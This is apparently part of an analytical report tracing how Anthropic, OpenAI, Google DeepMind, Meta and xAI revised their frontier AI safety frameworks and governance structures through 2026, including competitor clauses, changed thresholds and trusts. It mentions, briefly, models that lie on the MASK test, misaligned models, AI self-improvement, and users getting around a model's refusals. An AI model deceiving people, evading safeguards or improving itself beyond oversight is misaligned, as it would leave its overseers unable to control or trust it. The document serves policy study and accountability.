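In 2023 Anthropic said that security for level 4 models might need to make theft prohibitively costly even for a state helped by many employees and the model itself, though it called this a guess. In version 2.1, it dropped its promise to define each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in clear groups, and promised to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

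By February 2026, Anthropic still described the policy's higher levels as "largely undefined". Drift is the best label for these two and a half years. Models kept improving while much of the standard intended for them remained unwritten, so the policy covered less and less of what the company was building. Drift usually means that an old rule stops working, whereas here the company had mostly not written the rule it promised, but the effect was the same.

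Version 3.0 then moved the stronger standard into its recommendations for the industry. For models that automate AI research, version 3.4 recommends security at roughly level 4 of a five-level scale developed by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search those records for signs of theft, sabotage and other threats. These measures may prove valuable, but Anthropic could complete the research projects without becoming secure against a state.

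The wording of the stronger standard remains, but whom it binds has changed. Zhu's category of relocation describes this change better than any of the four types from political science. Displacement is the closest of the four, because the company openly replaced an expected requirement with a different one.

### A threshold that kept its name

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it dramatically accelerated progress. In version 3.4, a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must help double the overall pace of progress.

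Anthropic settled two ambiguities about this doubling in 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to include doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. This condition is harder to meet, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Under version 3.4, AI tools that make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be do not cross the threshold if other factors hold the overall rate of progress constant or reduce it.

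Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should detect when AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the existing trend may continue. The distinction is sensible, but a model that contributes so much to research could be dangerous even if overall progress does not speed up.

Both decisions made the threshold harder to meet. They resemble conversion because the threshold kept its name while its meaning narrowed. But conversion normally leaves the text unchanged, whereas Anthropic edited it and published redlines. A company could have reinterpreted the threshold quietly without doing either.

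The narrower wording also did not keep the company below the threshold for long. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This would be surprising if the summer's revision had been a way of avoiding the threshold.

### What Anthropic added

The most substantial additions in version 3.0 are the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, and any model used only internally that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its precautions and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss past decisions and any failure to follow practices it described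 earlier.

Earlier versions of the policy focused mostly on whether a model had crossed a threshold. A Risk Report must also cover risks below the threshold, and Anthropic promises to disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A promise to pause could not have given the public this information. But Anthropic can conclude in a report that a risk is high and still proceed, as long as it explains why and gets the required approvals.

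The policy requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may stop them from publishing criticism only if it would reveal confidential information. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review in other cases, required its approval of the reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings. These powers are also layering, but they strengthen the policy by making it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer or avoid a review. The board could still remove them, because it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

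Early evidence suggests that reviewers are willing to disagree with Anthropic. Zinner writes that METR read the unredacted section on AI research in the August 2026 report and thought the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. Redactions also prevented METR from passing on some of Anthropic's forecasts, so readers learned of the disagreement but could not see all the evidence behind it.

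Version 3.4 tightened one requirement for these reports and loosened two others. Anthropic now has to show where it has removed material from the public version. But it no longer has to share the complete report with all staff who have ordinary clearance, only with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said this was because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. The policy relies partly on employees to object if a public report is misleading, so a smaller audience weakens that check. A report may also now describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. The August report used the full 30 days: it was published on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July.

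The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". It promises to try not to lower goals just because it is failing to reach them.

Outsiders can learn more from some of the results so far than from others. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only that it start them. A later, more demanding goal was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company made the comparison itself, using bounties it had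 run between April and September.

Anthropic can also expand the Roadmap. In October it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported. A public deadline puts some pressure on a company, and Anthropic says its earlier policy had the same effect. But if Anthropic misses the date, the current policy requires it only to say so.

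### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite, announced it in a long post, and argued publicly for its central change, whereas most theories of gradual change concern rules that weaken unnoticed. Displacement is the right label for the removal of the pause, but "hollowing out" fits poorly, because the company did not pretend that the old promise was still in force. The term fits the policy as a whole somewhat better, because the policy kept its name while its main purpose shifted from restricting the company to informing the public.

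Anthropic first argued that developers face a collective action problem, because one that pauses while the rest continue loses much of its ability to do safety research and influence others. The company had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would have recognised the danger and required all developers to adopt similar safeguards. But it now judged that US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

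Anthropic also argued that some of its future standards might be impossible for one company to meet. Its example was the highest of RAND's five security levels, which RAND described as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. This is a fair defence against the charge that it hollowed out the policy, since easy definitions would have attracted less criticism than an open retreat.

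However, the example is evidence only that the fifth and highest RAND level is out of reach. Version 3.4 recommends roughly the fourth level for the industry, and a company could have committed to that level while leaving the fifth for later.

The third part of the case is that the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear results that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. This is the best evidence of learning in the policy's history, because nobody could have known in 2023 how these tests would turn out.

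Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the new version in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. One of his concerns is that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. A company that faces no automatic penalty can be more candid about danger. The announcement in November that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI research somewhat supports this argument. But a threshold with no automatic penalty also restrains the company less. Meeting the AI research threshold leads to more monitoring, research and reporting, and requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful.

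Karnofsky expected people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He said that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The footnote in version 2.0 supports this account, but version 1.0 supports it much less, because its emergency clause was narrow and it ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse.

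Critics saw a broken promise, and version 1.0 gives them good grounds. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected its main commitments on level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints", and that it would pause whenever its safety measures fell behind, whether or not governments helped. Yet in 2026 the company said it had recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some later standards alone. If so, it knew of an important condition on its promise to pause and left it out of the sentence that people remembered.

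The problem of careless rivals was also known early. ARC Evals raised it a week after the policy came out and proposed an openly declared exception, which Anthropic could have adopted in 2023. Anthropic learned only later that governments were moving slowly and that its tests gave unclear answers, both of which made the old promise harder to keep.

The timing supports either side. Anthropic says that it chose to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, which is more honest than waiting until just before a launch. But two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an AI research threshold. A promise to pause has little practical effect until a company comes close to having to keep it, and Anthropic dropped its promise at about that point.

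If the company is sincere in its argument from collective action, it should also work hard for rules that bind everyone. Its record on this is disputed. In October 2026 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised the company's leaked draft of an AI bill as "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz still credited Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial sacrifice, but thought a company could be the best available and still not be good enough. The following month, Amodei proposed legislation to require audits and evaluators working inside companies, and to limit the speed of AI development, but still considered stopping development altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

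The research organisation GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic on the removal of the pause commitment. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. This argument is persuasive if the company would have broken the promise. But outsiders cannot check this, and a company that can withdraw any promise it expects to break has less reason to prepare to keep its promises.

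GovAI valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It declined to say whether the update would do more good than harm, since that depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded. It hoped other companies would adopt similar reports but worried they would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

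## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have explained their revisions less fully than Anthropic, and xAI has not explained its revisions at all. Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026, contains two labelled versions each of OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, four of Google DeepMind's and five of xAI's. The latest versions date from April 2025 for OpenAI, April 2026 for Google DeepMind and Meta, and the end of June 2026 for xAI. The same few kinds of edit recur across the four companies.

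### Exceptions added to existing rules

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". Sixteen months later, it replaced that document with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A footnote in the new version covers models derived from one below the High threshold by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning (training it further) or quantisation (storing its weights less precisely to cut running costs). Such models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable.

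OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and needed procedures that could keep up. The exception is sensible for quantised models, because storing weights less precisely rarely makes a model better at anything. It is harder to defend for fine-tuned models, because further training is a normal way to improve a model. Someone at the company now has to suspect a large gain before the extra measures apply, but developers usually discover such gains by testing. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the footnote.

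The changelog does mention the other exception, a competitor clause. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
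- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI listed this under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk its own model adds to what already exists. But the 2023 framework contained no exception for rivals' behaviour, so the change was more an addition than a clarification.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 in September 2025. According to Zhu, it lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model, which version 2.0 did not. Both provisions are examples of layering.

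### Triggers that lost their numbers

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 included a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model crossed this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

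The loss of "2x" is the most obvious change, but the other two edits may matter more. The figure was only an example, and there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI research. Without "can", a model that could speed up research does not cross the threshold until someone has used it to do so, so the threshold is a poor early warning. Removing the fixed years allows the standard of comparison to move. If AI had already accelerated research in 2025 and 2026, those faster years could become part of the "historical rates" against which the company judges the next model.

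xAI removed a number from its rule for deploying models. In December 2025 it required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie, and planned to add thresholds based on other tests. In June 2026 it replaced this with unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include "a margin of security". The old rule offered little protection, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. But outsiders could check it, and they cannot check the new one. Zhu found no published reason for the change.

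OpenAI also dropped a numerical trigger. Its 2023 framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version instead covers any release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, settles unclear cases. OpenAI had a good reason to stop relying on compute. It wrote that advances in reasoning could now unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a compute-based rule might miss a dangerous model. However, it gave this as a reason for faster testing methods, and did not mention in the changelog that it had removed the compute trigger.

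OpenAI kept a numerical criterion in its highest threshold for AI self-improvement but made it more demanding. In 2023, one sign of Critical ability was a model that could independently find a twofold gain in computing efficiency. In 2025, one sign was a model that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained this for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and added an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It tied the comparison to 2024, so a general speed-up in AI progress cannot shift the baseline as it can in Google DeepMind's version.

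### Outside parties and named bodies

OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. It also said independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants deeper testing, and if so it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It still promises regular outside audits of its security, but not of its evaluations.

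OpenAI's 2023 promise of audits was weaker than it looks, because the Safety Advisory Group could decide how often they took place, and OpenAI assumed in its worked examples that it could find competent auditors. Good outside testers may also have been scarce. Even so, the 2023 text gave outsiders a reason to ask when the next audit would be. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can reply that no audit was warranted.

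OpenAI also loosened some of its internal checks. In 2023 it planned to report to the board every month on risks and possible protective measures, and it promised to send the board appropriate documents without being asked. By 2025 the framework no longer provided for a monthly report, although the board's safety committee could still demand reports and review decisions, and the board could reverse those decisions. The later version also omitted the commitment by the company's leaders to consult the board when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group.

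OpenAI also changed the rules for amending the framework. In 2023, a team proposing an amendment had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for the change "(and evidence against)". In 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation. OpenAI may still collect evidence on both sides, but its published rules no longer require it. In the changelog, OpenAI describes the revisions to governance as a clarification.

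Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three councils to review its decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". A company that often reorganises has good reason not to name its committees. The vaguer wording also lets Google DeepMind choose which committee is appropriate, and outsiders no longer know which one to ask.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included a commitment to have outside red teams, testers who try to defeat a model's protections, examine its safeguards. The company replaced that commitment in August. Zhu coded the new version as weaker because of who now does the testing.

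### Softer consequences

Meta made the most conspicuous change of this kind. In its first framework, Meta wrote that if a model gave significant help toward a catastrophe, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Under the April 2026 version, Meta will not deploy such a model externally "unless we have strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta announced the change in its changelog, as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

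The difference in practice is smaller than those labels suggest. Under the old rule, staff also had to add safeguards that would reduce the risk to moderate, which implies that Meta might eventually release the model. The new rule sets a standard of evidence, including resistance to deliberate attack. Zhu counted the change as a weakening only under the rule for mixed changes. However, staff now start from a plan for release rather than a refusal to release.

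OpenAI made a comparable change with less emphasis. In 2023 it would deploy a model only if the risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or below. In 2025 it could deploy a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules allow the release of a dangerous model with good enough protections, but OpenAI changed how it judges those protections. It used to rerun the capability tests on the protected model. It called this method "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. That looks like real learning, because a model may refuse every question in a standard test and still answer a user who knows how to get around its refusals.

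In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions can be right, because the new procedure is more thorough but OpenAI does not state how much remaining risk it would accept.

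OpenAI also stopped promising yearly safety drills and disclosed this in its changelog. It preferred to test its safeguards continuously. But the drills were meant to rehearse how the company would respond to a fast-moving emergency, including under "the pressures of our business or our culture", and testing a model's safeguards does not show whether executives would stop a launch.

Google DeepMind softened its commitment to revise its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The wording changed from "will be updated through red-teaming" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

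### Edits under an unchanged version number

Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025. By 28 March, a different file carried the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers. The framework had applied to models that would match or exceed the abilities of the best existing ones, but now it applied only to those that would exceed them. Meta could therefore build a model as capable as its strongest rival's without the framework applying to it.

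Meta also changed its rule against release so that it applied to models that help bring about "a threat scenario", rather than "a catastrophic outcome". The new wording is more precise, but it might not cover a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe in a way Meta has not described. Zhu judged both edits material and found no account of them, so someone who had saved the February file would have had no reason to download it again.

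Google DeepMind also replaced its file that month to correct a link, and added a page recording the correction. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework two days after publishing it. It removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from a list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not count this as a material change.

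Meta's edit is the clearest silent change at the four companies because it affected every commitment in the document. The deletion may still have been a drafting correction, if Meta never meant to cover models that only equal existing ones, but Meta published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

### Changes that made the rules stricter

The four companies also tightened commitments and added new ones, some more than others. The counts below come from Zhu.

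| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 weakened its framework on balance, and version 3.1, seven months later, strengthened it. The company announced version 3.0 in a post about "strengthening" the framework, although that version weakened more than twice as many commitments as it strengthened. Version 3.1 suggests that weakening does not simply build up from one revision to the next, since a company set on weakening its framework would have had no need for it. The company's account of version 3.1 was still one-sided, because it did not clearly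 announce any of that version's six weakenings.

Meta added 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision Zhu traced, but Zhu's figures imply that it clearly announced only about 15 of them. If the company had treated its changelog mainly as publicity, it would have advertised them. Inattention explains the omissions better than a wish to impress outsiders, and it also makes Meta's silence about some of the commitments it weakened look less suspicious.

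OpenAI's additions include safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company now requires such safeguards before it uses a model with High cybersecurity ability internally on a large scale. The critical post called this emphasis on internal use "much better" than the old framework's single sentence on alignment, but described the proposed safeguards as inadequate.

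OpenAI also raised some of its thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical threat counted as Critical, the level that can stop development. By 2025, a model had to enable a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without people to count as Critical, so help with known threats counted only as High. In cybersecurity, the company made Critical easier to reach. One way to reach it had been to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which OpenAI changed to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

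The changelog does not mention the cybersecurity edit, which later affected the basis for rating a model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, the first to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, that finding alone would not have been enough, although Astra might have qualified by the other route, devising new attack strategies.

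The rating also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which set no standard for Critical safeguards and required development to halt until OpenAI had specified one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement.

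This is drift, since the framework's text had not changed as the models advanced. Protection had not necessarily fallen. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new monitoring and isolation measures that went beyond the framework. But the company's rules for its most dangerous model were spread across a series of posts, which it could replace more easily than a versioned policy.

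### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the framework that California law requires and as a public summary of the one that the European Union's code of practice requires. OpenAI stressed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic has a similar compliance document.

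The new framework is broader in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also brings back persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had dropped. The 2023 Preparedness Framework had thresholds for persuasion, up to a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

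A year later, "harmful manipulation" was one of four risk categories in the legal document. The law thus seems to have led OpenAI to restore a subject it had chosen to leave out, though in a weaker form. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no capability levels for manipulation, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

OpenAI also promised to publish material changes to this document, with justifications, in a changelog within 30 days, which it did not promise for the Preparedness Framework. Its commitment to consult outside experts is weaker, since it says only that it "may" seek their input.

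Having two frameworks makes it harder to tell which of OpenAI's promises are binding. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies under this law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry no penalty under the law, and OpenAI could weaken that promise without having to justify the change under it. However, a company might make fewer ambitious promises if it feared a fine for each one, so a separate voluntary document may allow it to make more of them.

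### Whether competitor clauses could lower standards together

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to weaken collectively. Suppose the safeguards of three developers stop 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts at misuse. If the third releases a dangerous model, and the other two have clauses like OpenAI's, both could weaken their safeguards to just above 60%, provided they judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. They could not go lower, because the clause requires each to remain more protective than the rival whose release triggered it.

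The decline could continue if one company's clause had no such floor. That company might fall to 50%, and the others could follow. Zhu does not mention a floor when summarising Google DeepMind's provision. Anthropic's policy adds to the problem in a different way. The company promises to delay only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful, so the promise becomes less likely to apply each time a rival relaxes its safeguards.

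OpenAI's condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because each company assesses only its own step. If five developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the total risk by 2% from the level the previous one left, the total rises by about 10%, even though no single increase looked meaningful to the company making it. The condition also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

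The argument for such clauses is strongest when one model can substitute for another. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second company's refusals prevent little, and they inconvenience scientists with legitimate questions. This reasoning does not apply to models that act dangerously on their own, because a second uncontrolled model is still dangerous when a rival already has one, and two may be worse than one. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all the risks the company tracks, including AI self-improvement.

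Some of OpenAI's other rules limit how far its competitor clause can weaken its safety commitments. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make the High threshold harder to reach. Its Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor clause. Under that framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, although the company decides what is acceptable.

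OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. This includes rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The three conditions in the competitor clause do not apply to this judgement. The group could therefore conclude that modest safeguards are enough because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard.

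This makes it hard to establish whether any company has relied on its rivals' behaviour. Any formal use of OpenAI's clause should be publicly recorded. The company's statement of 18 August 2026 on Astra announces no such use and describes tighter safeguards instead. Zhu does not report a case at any of the four companies, but a comparison of policy texts would probably miss one. Google DeepMind could also give some weight to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model, without changing its framework.

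## Changes to ownership, boards and trusts

How firmly a safety framework holds depends on the people who can amend it, and those people answer to whoever can replace them. At Anthropic the board approves each new version, so whoever elects the directors has indirect power over the policy. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a designated alternate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Both companies built unusual structures to keep investors from controlling such decisions, and both have added to those structures as they raised more money.

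### OpenAI, from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its stated purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that in such a charity, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties.

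Donations didn't cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity. Staff moved into one of them and received equity too. On paper the charity gave up nothing, because its board still oversaw the whole organisation and one subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI also capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in. The limit was loose, since Microsoft, which invested $13 billion, would have reached it only after earning $1.3 trillion.

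The change was a case of layering. The old board stayed in charge, but it now oversaw a business whose employees and main supplier of computing power stood to lose money if the board put the mission first.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board. Their successors came mainly from senior posts in government and the technology industry. The board still had all the legal powers it had held in 2015, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff.

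The episode is good evidence of that dependence but weaker evidence about safety. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, although Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Staff may have rebelled out of loyalty, or because the board explained its decision badly, as much as to protect their shares.

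In December 2024 OpenAI announced it would turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left OpenAI's charity mostly giving out grants, with little control over the business.

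The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed it, left the charity with much more than the earlier version would have. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company's equity. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. According to the Delaware attorney general's account of the review, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

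The foundation may find these powers awkward to use. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would be overruling themselves, and Aprill thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI reduced the overlap slightly in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's. The staff could also revolt again, but they could not cancel an agreement with a state attorney general by threatening to resign. The attorneys general had a say only because OpenAI had started as a charity. The 2015 structure therefore still had some force after two rounds of additions, though outside officials had to apply it.

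### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic first organised itself as a public benefit corporation and added other governance structures later. That form lets directors favour the mission over shareholders' financial interests but does little to require it. Courts rarely second-guess how directors balance the two, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue over that balance.

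Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by the company's legal advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes "Class T" shares that let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Under the charter of May 2024, the trust would gain three of five board seats in May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board has since grown to seven members, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

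Anthropic's trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but for more than four months in 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, the trust's directors were not a majority. One of them resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October, when the LessWrong user loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; the president, Daniela Amodei; and a director elected by investors. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the three directors the trust had not chosen could win any vote on which they agreed, unless he had a conflict of interest.

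The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and trustees have since chosen new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The notice requirement gives Amodei a chance to object early but no power to veto an appointment.

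The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the trustees have changed. Most of the first trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic AI risk. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

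Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with established reputations elsewhere may be harder for a company to pressure. But trustees without a technical background in AI must rely on Anthropic to explain how dangerous its models are, which is the kind of dependence Vaughan found at NASA.

The trustees' formal powers are also limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market filing rules out any role for them in daily management or setting strategy. They act mainly through the directors they choose, apart from some review powers under the scaling policy. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

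### Who can override the trust

Before the listing, nothing in Anthropic's charter let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. The trust agreement was secret, and loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed the agreement with its application to go public on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz read the filing and concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

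Founders and employees are roughly the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal procedure for overriding the trustees. A sensible argument for this procedure is that trustees who appoint each other could become incompetent or pursue some cause of their own, and somebody has to be able to stop them. If the employees care more about safety than the trustees do, the override also protects the mission. But most employees of a successful company own stock in it, and they would be voting on whether to keep a body designed to resist the financial incentives that stock creates.

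Lawsuits are the other check on the trustees. Anthropic's advisers said in 2023 that the company could sue them, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it pursue a profitable and unsafe strategy.

### The founders' share

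Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before its first public sale of shares, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
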